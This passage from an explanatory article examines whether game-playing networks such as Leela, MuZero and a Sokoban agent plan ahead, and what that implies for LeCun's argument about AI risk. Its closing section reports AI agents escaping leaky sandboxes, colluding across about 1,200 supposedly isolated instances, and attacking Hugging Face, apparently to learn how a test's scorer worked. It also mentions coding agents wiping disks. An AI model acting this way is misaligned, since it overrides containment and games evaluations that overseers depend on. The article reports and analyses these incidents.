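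Cruz says the results can't settle whether T82 plans or matches sophisticated patterns. A player who has seen many knight sacrifices followed by a rook mate might also connect g6 with h4 without working through the moves. Tests on positions unlike the training data, which Cruz proposes as future work, would help separate the two explanations.

### Wins that the last layers discard

A network can also find a winning move and then play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* presents 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer of T82 preferred the winning move but the final output didn't. To read a move from every layer, the researchers cancelled the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the policy output.

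Lookahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. The third move's landing square still mattered, and a probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that T82 solved. In some puzzles, the connection from the third move to the first was also essential to the earlier layers' answer. Cutting that connection removed the winning move from first place in 29.9% of the puzzles where patching had detected lookahead and the second-to-last layer still preferred the winning move.

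The researchers also used T82's value output to rate the positions after the winning move and after the move its policy had picked. It rated the position after the winning move higher in 97.0% of the puzzles. This one-ply comparison shows that the value output usually identified the better position, even though the policy had picked the worse move.

In 87.3% of these puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and T82 usually chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspect that training biased T82 toward safe moves. To test this, they shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer in a direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats. T82 then solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

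That result supports their explanation, but the shift did more than restore discarded answers. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The shift made the network play more boldly, and bold moves work more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions. In the same set, T82 solved 519 puzzles that it had previously missed, but missed 129 that it had previously solved.

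The last layer's caution usually improves play. The complete network reached a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for moves read from the second-to-last layer. The training target also favored the correct move. When the researchers ran the kind of search that had produced T82's training data, the winning move received 93.1% of the visits on average. They conclude that T82 learned a habit that suits most positions and applied it in positions where it doesn't work.

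### Separate pathways for rival moves

Lin and colleagues traced how BT4, a newer Leela network, arrives at its moves. They broke the computation in each layer into *features*, each of which responds to something fairly specific, such as a pawn of the player's own or a square that an enemy rook defends. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they selected the 100 features with the most influence on that move. They then measured the overlap,

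features shared by both moves / features used by either move.

The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of each move's 100. When BT4 clearly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.63%, or about three features. Two random sets would overlap by 0.17%. So BT4 computes the scores of rival moves largely in parallel, which fits Cruz's results for T82. It compares the scores at the output and picks the move with the highest one.

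The features also help explain why BT4 missed the mate in one on h7. When Lin and colleagues switched off a single feature that responds to White's own pawn on g2, the probability BT4 gave the mating move rose from 28.8% to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had nearly the same effect. In another test, they copied the feature for squares defended by Black's rook onto h7, where the mating queen would land, and the probability fell to 9.3%.

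BT4 therefore took into account whether Black could defend h7. Looking further ahead would not have corrected its error, because the game ends with the next move. This is only one position, though, and the tests don't show how many of BT4's mistakes have a similar cause.

### What would count as search

These experiments give good evidence that future moves are represented in a network's activations and affect its choice of move. They also give some evidence that rival lines are represented together. None of them shows a network doing what MCTS does, which would require it to represent several lines, estimate where each one leads and choose a move because its line ends better. The work on T82's third moves did not test whether the network compares the outcomes of lines before it produces its scores, and Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such a comparison in Sokoban without finding one.

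T82's size also limits how many lines of play it can compare. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 22 billion possible lines of seven moves. T82 holds 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers per layer, so it can't represent each of those lines separately. It can follow at most a few that it has learned to pick out.

Lookahead depth is also limited, because T82 has 15 layers for every position and any step that depends on an earlier step's result needs a later layer. An MCTS program can extend a promising line for as long as time allows. The limit Cruz found near the seventh move is consistent with BT4's lower accuracy on longer mates, although the two results come from different networks.

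The Sokoban agent plans much further ahead than Leela, but it has no opponent whose replies could spoil its plans. It can also extend its computation by waiting, since each step runs its three layers another three times. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved all of them up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones, however long it waited.

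It is also unclear how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. The researchers selected the original 22,500 puzzles from a collection of 900,000, keeping only those that T82 solved, that a much weaker network found difficult, and in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the full collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17% of the selected puzzles. Leela may look ahead much less, or not at all, in quiet positions with many reasonable replies.

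A "search-free" player may therefore still compute something about the future when it chooses a move. T82 and the Sokoban agent both play without an external search, but they use information about later moves to choose the next one. The Sokoban agent learned to do this from rewards alone, without a search to copy. A search-free network's high rating doesn't by itself show that skilled play is possible without prediction. To show that, researchers would also have to examine the network's activations and establish that its choices don't depend on representations of future moves.

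## Whether search and simulation during training count as prediction

Even if a network's activations did not represent future moves, its skill might still come from predictions that another program made during training. DeepMind's chess transformer plays without search, but it learned from moves that Stockfish had rated by searching. DQN learned Atari games without help from a search program. The table sorts the main systems by how they learned about the consequences of actions during training.

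| Source of the consequences | Systems | What the network learned from |
|---|---|---|
| A search program | Leela, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's chess transformer | Visit counts of a tree search, or Stockfish's rating of each move |
| Trial and error in the game | DQN, OpenAI Five, the network that played Barrage Stratego | Rewards that followed its own actions |
| Practice in a learned model | SimPLe, DreamerV3 | Rewards that the model predicted |
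| Human players | AlphaStar's first stage, AlphaGo's first policy network | Moves by people who may have looked ahead |
| Other trained agents | Gato, in most of its control tasks | Actions of reinforcement-learning specialists |

Some systems fit more than one row. AlphaStar later learned by trial and error. Leela's policy output learned from visit counts, but Miłosz and colleagues note that its value output learned from the results of games. The chess transformer also draws indirectly on some human knowledge. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the evaluation network inside Stockfish 16 learned from an earlier Stockfish that relied on human rules of thumb.

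### Earlier foresight or none

On one view, these agents' competence still depends on foresight, but the foresight happened before the game. The term "amortized planning" suggests this. If the transformer rates a sacrifice highly, that is because Stockfish searched the consequences of moves in millions of other positions. The argument is convincing for the transformer and for Leela's policy, because both learned only from the results of searches. It is much weaker for DQN, because its training never compared possible futures.

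During DQN's training, the Atari emulator computed only what followed the action DQN had actually taken. A robot learning in a real room gets the same kind of information from the room. Someone who holds that skill requires prediction could count the emulator's computation as prediction, but then all learning from experience would count, and the claim would be true by definition.

People who hold the opposing view consider only what the finished agent does when it acts. A driver can follow a route competently without having planned it, and the same could be true of a network that learned from a search. They may add that learning from actual outcomes isn't prediction, since the outcomes have already happened.

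DQN learns to predict how much reward will follow, but not which events will bring it. Its training target adds the reward just received to an estimate of the reward still to come. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, use the standard term "reward prediction error" for the gap between this sum and the agent's earlier estimate. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call such an estimate a *cached* value, a single number that summarises the long-run future without recording what it contains.

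### Taking the search out of MuZero

Researchers can measure how much a network's skill depends on search during training. MuZero uses search to compute its policy's training targets, to choose moves while gathering experience, and to choose moves in the final test. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these uses off in different combinations and trained each version ten times on eight tasks.

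The table shows median scores for versions that played the final test without search. A score of 0 is the level of an untrained network, and 100 is the level of the full MuZero, which also searched during the test. Acrobot is a double pendulum that the agent must swing upright, Cheetah and Humanoid are simulated bodies, and Minipacman is a simplified Ms. Pacman with changing mazes.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Search for both |
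|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

With search removed only from the test, MuZero's median score was 90.3. With search also removed from training, except for one step of lookahead in computing the targets, it was 46.7. In most of these tasks, MuZero benefits more from search while it learns than while it plays, which supports the view that the lookahead happens during training instead of play. The clear exceptions are Acrobot, which lost two thirds of its score without search in the test, and Go, where the win rate against the program Pachi fell from 72% to 40%. Hamrick and colleagues didn't test a version that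 searched only in the final test.

The results don't show that search during training is necessary. Every version of an agent trained for the same number of steps, so the weaker ones might have caught up with more training. In Sokoban, the version that searched only to choose its training moves learned nothing, yet the model-free agent of Guez and colleagues learned to solve nearly all new levels. That version's failure therefore reflects a particular training method and budget.

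MuZero agents also learned to play reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go, when their searches during training looked at most two steps ahead. This is probably because each short search ends with the network's own value estimates, which already reflect what tends to happen later. Information about distant consequences can then pass from later positions' estimates to earlier ones, as in Q-learning, without any search looking that far ahead. If so, much of the long-range knowledge in MuZero's weights came from the same process that trained DQN.

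Looking ahead with the exact rules can make play worse. Hamrick and colleagues made trained Sokoban agents rate the position after each of the five possible actions and choose the action that led to the highest-rated one. The agents did much worse than when they followed their policy alone, apparently because their value estimates were unreliable for positions reached by actions they rarely took. In chess, the same one-step procedure made both AlphaZero's and Leela's networks stronger.

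### A chess network that improved without search

Miłosz and colleagues' self-play experiment is a harder case for both views. Their network improved slightly without any tree search, but it started from Leela's weights, which already encoded a policy distilled from search.

The penalty for moving away from that policy may not have been necessary, since a version trained without it gained 9.8 ± 8.2 Elo points. The starting weights mattered more, because the network mostly learned to choose better among moves it had already learned from the search to consider.

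The small gain is therefore evidence only that self-play without search can improve a chess network that is already strong. An experiment would have to start from random weights to show that such self-play can produce a strong network. The Barrage network is better evidence that search is unnecessary, because its training used no tree search at any stage.

### Changing the reward after training

Psychologists had a similar dispute about animals. Edward Thorndike held that a rat rewarded for pressing a lever learns to connect the situation with the response. The food strengthens this connection but isn't part of what the rat learns. Edward Tolman held that animals learn something more like a map, which includes what each action leads to. A well-trained rat would press the lever in either case, so watching it perform can't show which account is right.

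The *revaluation test* can. Drummond and Niv describe its usual form:

1. *Training.* A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. *Revaluation.* Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by giving the rat a drug that makes it ill after eating.
3. *Test.* The rat can press the lever again, but no food arrives, so it can't learn from new results.

If the rat expects the lever to bring that food, it should press less from the start. A rat that has only a habit should press as before, since nothing has happened to weaken the habit. Experiments have found both patterns. After moderate training, such as four daily sessions, rats pressed much less. After extensive training, such as 15 sessions, they went on pressing for food they no longer wanted. When rats had two actions that each earned a different food, they remained sensitive to the change even after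 long training.

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain has both a planner and a store of cached values, and relies on whichever is more certain at the time. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, participants who relied more on a model in a decision task also adapted more when one kind of reward lost its value. The strength of their model-free learning made no detectable difference.

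### A habit, a value learner and a planner

A small grid shows how the test separates different kinds of agent. The agent starts at S, moves left or right, and keeps going until it reaches a reward. Rewards A and B are both worth 10, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

```
 # # # # # # # #
 # A . S . . B #
 # # # # # # # #
```

Going left from S is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going right is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. After training, all three agents go left. Now the reward at A drops to 0, and each agent learns this without making the trip.

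| Agent | What it has stored | First trip after the change | Later trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | "At S, go left" | Left | Left |
| Value learner | Left 9, right 8.1 | Left | Right from the third trip |
| Planner | The map and the reward at each end | Right | Right |

The planner calculates that going left is now worth 0 and going right is still worth 8.1. The value learner can't use the news because its value of 9 for going left doesn't record that the reward comes from A. It has to go left and receive no reward before its values change. If each update closes half the gap, the first trip lowers the value of the last step before A from 10 to 5. On the second trip, the value of going left from S gets a target of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and drops from 9 to 6.75. That is below 8.1, so the agent goes right on its third trip.

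A change in the rules has a similar effect. Suppose A keeps its reward but an invisible barrier now blocks the way left, so an agent that tries to go left stays at S. The planner goes right as soon as it learns of the barrier. The value learner runs into the barrier three times, and its estimate for going left falls to 8.55, then 8.12, then 7.72.

The habit goes left every time. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* models a habit as a head start that an option gains from past choices, so repeating a useless action can make it more likely. On the first trip, the habit and the value learner behave identically, so experimenters can tell them apart only by letting them learn from the new results. Most of the policy networks described so far don't update their weights during a match, and a value network frozen in the same way would keep going left, as the habit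 does.

Kool (2018) points out that an agent with a model can pursue a new goal without relearning the model, but needs more time and computation than one that looks up a stored value. If someone corrected the old rewards in an agent's replay memory and trained the agent on it again, the agent could learn to go right without another trip. This is one reason to regard such a memory as a kind of model.

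### When the test can mislead

An agent without a planner can pass a poorly designed revaluation test. Suppose a network was trained on thousands of corridors with visible walls in different places. When it sees a new wall to the left, it could go right at once because it has learned how to respond to walls. The experimenter therefore has to change something whose effects the training didn't cover, while still giving the agent a way to find out about the change.

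A planner can also fail if it looks only a short way ahead. In the grid, an agent that looks one step ahead and then relies on old values would still go left from S, because it would foresee the missing reward only from the square next to A. Rats have shown much the same pattern. In an experiment by Balleine and colleagues that Drummond and Niv describe, hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. After eating their fill, the rats pulled the chain, the action closer to the food, much less, but they kept pressing the lever.

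Game programs that combine search with a trained network should have the same weakness. In chess, the game is a draw by stalemate if the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. If a new rule made stalemate a loss for that player, AlphaZero's search could apply the rule to any stalemate it reached. Otherwise, the program would rely on a network that had learned to value stalemates as draws. It would probably adapt well in simple endgames and poorly in the opening.

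Hamrick and colleagues' experiments with Minipacman support this expectation. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on a different kind of maze. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, and scores dropped sharply with more than 125 simulations per move. Searching with the game's real rules helped somewhat more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But these agents still scored far below agents trained on the new kind of maze, because their search relied on a policy and values learned on the original mazes.

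### Words and behaviour

Two people can agree on every label in the chess transformer's training data and every move it will play, yet disagree about whether it plans, because they define "plan" differently. Whether a cached value counts as a prediction is also a matter of definition. The agent in the grid goes left whether we call the 9 a forecast of reward or a stored preference.

DQN and the Barrage network show that an agent can become skilled at some games without search during training. MuZero's results show that search can make learning much more effective for the same number of training steps. In chess, the strongest search-free networks all learned from search, so their results don't show how strong a network could become without it.

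Whether a skilled agent adapts at once when a reward or rule changes is also a factual question, and it can't be settled by a high rating. Neither Ruoss and colleagues nor Miłosz and colleagues changed the rules of chess after training. If the stalemate rule changed, their networks would almost certainly still treat stalemate as a draw, because their input wouldn't include the change. The same is probably true of T82, even though it uses information about later moves to choose the next one. Its weights also determine which endings it treats as good, so it could look several moves ahead and still aim for the wrong result.

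## What the games say about agents in the open world

A chess network that keeps treating stalemate as a draw after the rule changes could still beat most people at ordinary chess. Whether such systems could be dangerous outside games is part of a wider dispute. The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and executive chairman of AMI Labs, which develops world models. He uses "world model" to mean a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action, which is also called a transition model.

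### The sceptical argument

LeCun and others make the points of the argument in different places. Put together, they run as follows:

1. A system can pursue a harmful goal effectively only if it can form a plan and carry it through.
2. To do that, it needs a world model that predicts the results of its actions.
3. Current AI systems have no such model.
4. Current systems therefore can't pursue harmful goals effectively.

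An article in Communications of the ACM argues for the first premise by distinguishing things that can cause damage from things that are dangerous. It says a dangerous entity has to decide on a goal, divide it into sub-goals and recognise when it has achieved each one. Language models, it argues, fail at the last step because they can't decide what is true. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* relays a Wall Street Journal interview in which LeCun says cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some reasoning and an ability to plan, and that AI lacks all of these.

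For the second premise, LeCun and Manyika (2026) explain in *Learning Abstractions* that a world model lets a system work out a series of actions that should lead to a goal state, even in a situation it has never encountered. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that predicting consequences is the only way to build a reliable agent.

The third premise comes from a lecture Yann LeCun gave in April 2026. He said that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He also criticizes models that reason in writing. The Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網, in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, reports his view that these models judge plans by how good the text sounds, not by how the world would change. The report gives an example: when asked whether to walk to a car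 wash 100 metres away, many language models recommend walking because it is close, although the car has to be there too.

LeCun doesn't quite accept the fourth step. In the Brown lecture he added that acting without foreseeing the consequences "might be dangerous", and 鉅亨網 reports that he considers language models inherently unsafe, citing coding agents that wiped disks by mistake. He expects accidents from systems without a world model, but rejects the idea that they could outmanoeuvre people.

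### Which premise the games test

The game results bear mainly on the second premise. The Barrage Stratego network outscored three of the world's best players without search or a transition model, and OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions. Under LeCun's definition, a world model has to predict the next state, and neither system was built with one. Skilled play over thousands of decisions therefore doesn't require a designer to supply a world model.

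The networks may still have learned part of a world model. The Sokoban agent represents the routes its boxes will take, and Leela's T82 network uses information about later moves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many kinds of model, and that a world model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. A sceptic could use this looser meaning to argue that the Sokoban agent succeeds because it has a small world model. That argument preserves the second premise but weakens the third, because a network might then acquire a world model in training without anyone planning or noticing it.

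A better defence is that the second premise concerns unfamiliar situations. LeCun says that a pure language model has to be trained for every situation it may encounter, and produces nonsense when a question falls outside its training. Game networks encounter few truly unfamiliar situations, so their strong play can't refute this version of the claim.

### What games supply and the world often lacks

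The rules of chess stay the same after training, but a robot's surroundings change. 鉅亨網 describes a 2025 test of seven robot-control models in which changes in lighting or camera angle greatly reduced the success rate. The chess experiments below change the conditions in a more controlled way.

A network that loses a game can start another, and Go-Explore gained even more by restoring saved states. A robot often can't undo a bad movement. An agent that must not fail has to learn in a simulator or from recordings, and recordings can leave it badly prepared for its own mistakes, as in the Pokémon agents' long battles.

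Early agents given only two hours of play per Atari game scored far below humans on average, but BBF later reached human level with the same amount of play. A shortage of practice is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2018, at least in a game that doesn't change.

A clear score helps an agent learn to play a game. DQN learned nothing in games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and OpenAI Five depended on extra rewards that its designers chose. LeCun points out that a computer can check a program or a mathematical proof, but people usually have to rate other answers, and the cost of rating grows with the range of questions.

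Games have a closed set of actions, so a chess program can rule out every illegal move before choosing one. StarCraft II has an enormous range of commands, and AlphaStar's training achieved little without human games to copy. Outside games, an agent often has no list of options to choose from.

Software development can also meet these conditions. A programmer can restore a damaged test machine, run the same task thousands of times and score the results with automatic tests. If the game results carry over anywhere, software is among the most likely places, and a robot working in an unfamiliar kitchen is among the least likely.

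### Chess with the wrong pieces

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a chess network on positions unlike its training data. They trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's preferred moves on positions from DeepMind's ChessBench dataset. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. The network chose from all possible moves, including illegal ones.

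| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
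| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

In unfamiliar positions, the network played much worse but still mostly followed the rules. On the crowded boards, with up to 15 white knights, nine in ten of its moves were legal, but almost none were among the best. In the unusual puzzles it made only four illegal moves, all with a pinned piece, which would have exposed the king to check. So what the network had learned about how pieces move also applied to combinations of pieces it had never seen.

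Some of the drop in the last column is an effect of the scoring. A puzzle has one clearly best move, but a starting position has many good ones, and a network gets no credit for picking a good move other than the one scored as correct.

Whole games avoid that problem. In ordinary chess, the network was rated 115 Elo points above Stockfish at skill level 2, a setting that weakens the engine with random errors. In Chess960 (Fischer random chess), it was rated 124 points below the same setting, a drop of about 240 points relative to an engine that searches. Its rating against the people and bots on Lichess did not drop, at 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that this is because human players also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings. An agent that handles unfamiliar situations badly may still do well against opponents who have the same difficulty.

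The network also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. Against five weakened versions of an engine that supports the variant, it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. Capturing material is a good habit in ordinary chess, and it happened to suit Black's new goal. Nothing in the input indicated that the goal had changed, so the 76 wins are not good evidence that the network adapted to it. An agent can pass a poorly chosen version of the revaluation test in this way.

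Horde also shows the benefit of limiting an agent to a closed set of actions. In Horde, 95.96% of the network's moves were legal, compared with 99.92% in ordinary chess. If its errors were independent, the network would play 40 moves without an illegal one 97% of the time in ordinary chess and 19% of the time in Horde.

This network was much weaker than DeepMind's or Leela's. Stronger networks may lose less, although DeepMind's smallest transformer lost about 500 points in Chess960.

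### When an agent must contain a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone who can give a sufficiently general agent different goals and watch its choices can work out how the agent's environment behaves. This result is relevant to both the second and third premises.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules never change, the agent sees the whole state, and every state can be reached from every other. A single game of chess fails this last condition because captured pieces don't return. The agent receives a goal of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. A failure rate of δ means that the agent's probability of achieving each such goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

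The proof uses either-or goals, which work like bets. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability when the agent pushes it. The experimenter asks the agent to push ten times and lets it choose between two ways to succeed: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If the true probability is 0.7, the door has a 35% chance of opening at most six times and a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. A competent agent therefore chooses "more than six" when k is 6 and "at most seven" when k is 7. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten without asking the agent for a prediction.

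For an action a in state s that leads to state s′ with probability P, the error of the recovered estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.10 with goals of 51 steps and at most 0.01 with goals of 5,001 steps. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the limit for 51 steps rises from 0.10 to 0.14. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore have learned its environment accurately, even if it fails often. Rare events are an exception, because for P = 0.01 and 51 steps the limit is 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about them.

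The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Such an agent needs only to rank its actions by how likely they are to succeed immediately, and it would choose the same one whether the chances were 60% and 50% or 90% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive useful bounds on the probabilities from these agents' choices.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with a single goal, because recovering all the probabilities takes choices made under several goals. A chess network can only try to win, so researchers can't ask it to bring a knight to a certain square within six moves and compare its choices under the two goals. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the network contains a model of chess, or that DQN and the Barrage network contain models of their games. They may contain them anyway, but researchers have to look inside the networks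 to find out.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. The requirement that agents do reasonably well at every goal is also unrealistic. The researchers tested agents that did not meet this requirement in a tiny random environment with 20 states and five actions, and the results were encouraging. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

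The original theorem left it unclear what an agent would have to learn if it couldn't see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to that case, and needs only goals built from two different sub-goals. An older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, faced the more damaging objection that it counts a policy as a model of the environment even if the policy takes the same action in every state. The new theorem avoids this because it recovers the actual probabilities.

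The theorem supports LeCun's second premise for general agents, but it makes the third premise harder to establish. A critic can't infer from a system's design that it has no world model, because any system that turned out to be general enough would have one. The critic has to show that the system fails at long and varied goals. The theorem also gives sceptics some support, since it implies that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it acts in.

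### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, removes several of the usual advantages. *Sensi* (2026) describes an interface in which the player sees a grid of up to 64 × 64 coloured cells and has eight actions, one of which restarts the game. The player isn't told what the other actions do, how the game works or what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games test whether a player can explore, choose its own goals and form a world model that predicts future states. The player still has a fixed set of actions and can restart without penalty.

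A preview of ARC-AGI-3 began in July 2025. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six games of eight to ten levels each, three of which were kept private for the ranking. Entries were ranked by levels completed, and the number of actions only broke ties. Agents could take up to 96,000 actions in a game, or more than 9,000 per level, so they could still learn by repetition. These conditions suited small learned agents. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a small convolutional network during play to predict which actions would change the screen, and used those actions to explore. The network predicted only whether the screen would change, not how, so it fell far short of a world model in LeCun's sense.

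The full benchmark of March 2026 penalized repetition. According to *VISTA* (2026), the scoring compares the agent with people playing for the first time. A completed level earns 100% if the agent used as many actions as the human baseline, up to 115% if it used fewer, and less than 100% if it used more. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. A score of 60% can therefore mean that an agent finished most levels but used more actions than the human baseline.

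People can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score by a frontier model at release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported 30.16% for that model. On 3 September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra on the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes screens to a model and returns its actions. The same day, Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The 62.7% score is the one to compare with other models' scores. The gap suggests that Astra fell short on the standard harness in large part because it lacked a good way to keep track of what it had already seen.

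Part of the early difficulty may have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five of the games as short strings of text, and on those versions people no longer needed fewer steps than the agents. The text versions don't match the originals exactly, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature.

The frontier models reason at length in writing before they act, and can consider what each action might do. Their scores therefore aren't evidence about search-free play, but they count against the third premise. If a system works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and finishes it in about as many moves as a person, it has probably predicted some results of its actions. LeCun could answer that a coloured grid is far simpler than a kitchen, and that a plausible written plan isn't a simulation. The first answer is sound, but the second becomes harder to defend as the scores rise,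 because a plan that merely sounds good shouldn't keep working in games that nobody has described.

### Two conclusions about risk

LeCun concludes that current systems pose an engineering problem. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. He called such incidents "totally preventable", because the agents did what they had been asked to do and the sandboxes meant to contain them leaked. He also argues that people wrongly equate intelligence with dominance, since the smartest humans aren't the ones in charge (The Decoder, *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*). This second argument doesn't depend on world models.

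The policies' failures are the best evidence from games that people could stop agents in the open world. A policy can seem expert until someone changes the pieces or exploits a blind spot. The Go expert on Wang's team, for example, exploited KataGo's misjudgement of loops. If open-world agents are as brittle, people who can change the situation should be able to stop them.

But even if the sceptical argument is right, it offers only temporary reassurance. LeCun wants to build systems that simulate the results of their actions and discard any plan that breaks a safety constraint. By the argument's first two premises, those systems would have the ability whose absence is supposed to make today's systems harmless. Their safety would depend on the constraints, and according to 鉅亨網, LeCun accepts that the constraints could be badly designed and the systems' predictions could be wrong.

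The strongest conclusion on the other side is that an agent without a built-in world model isn't necessarily safe. If a task has a score and allows endless practice, training can produce a policy that beats experts, regardless of what the policy predicts. An agent that becomes good at many long goals will also contain a model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. The Hugging Face incident shows the kind of harm agents can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. These agents could reason in writing, so the incident doesn't show what a search-free policy could do. In his reply, LeCun discussed how OpenAI should have contained the agents and didn't dispute that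 they were able to carry out the attack.
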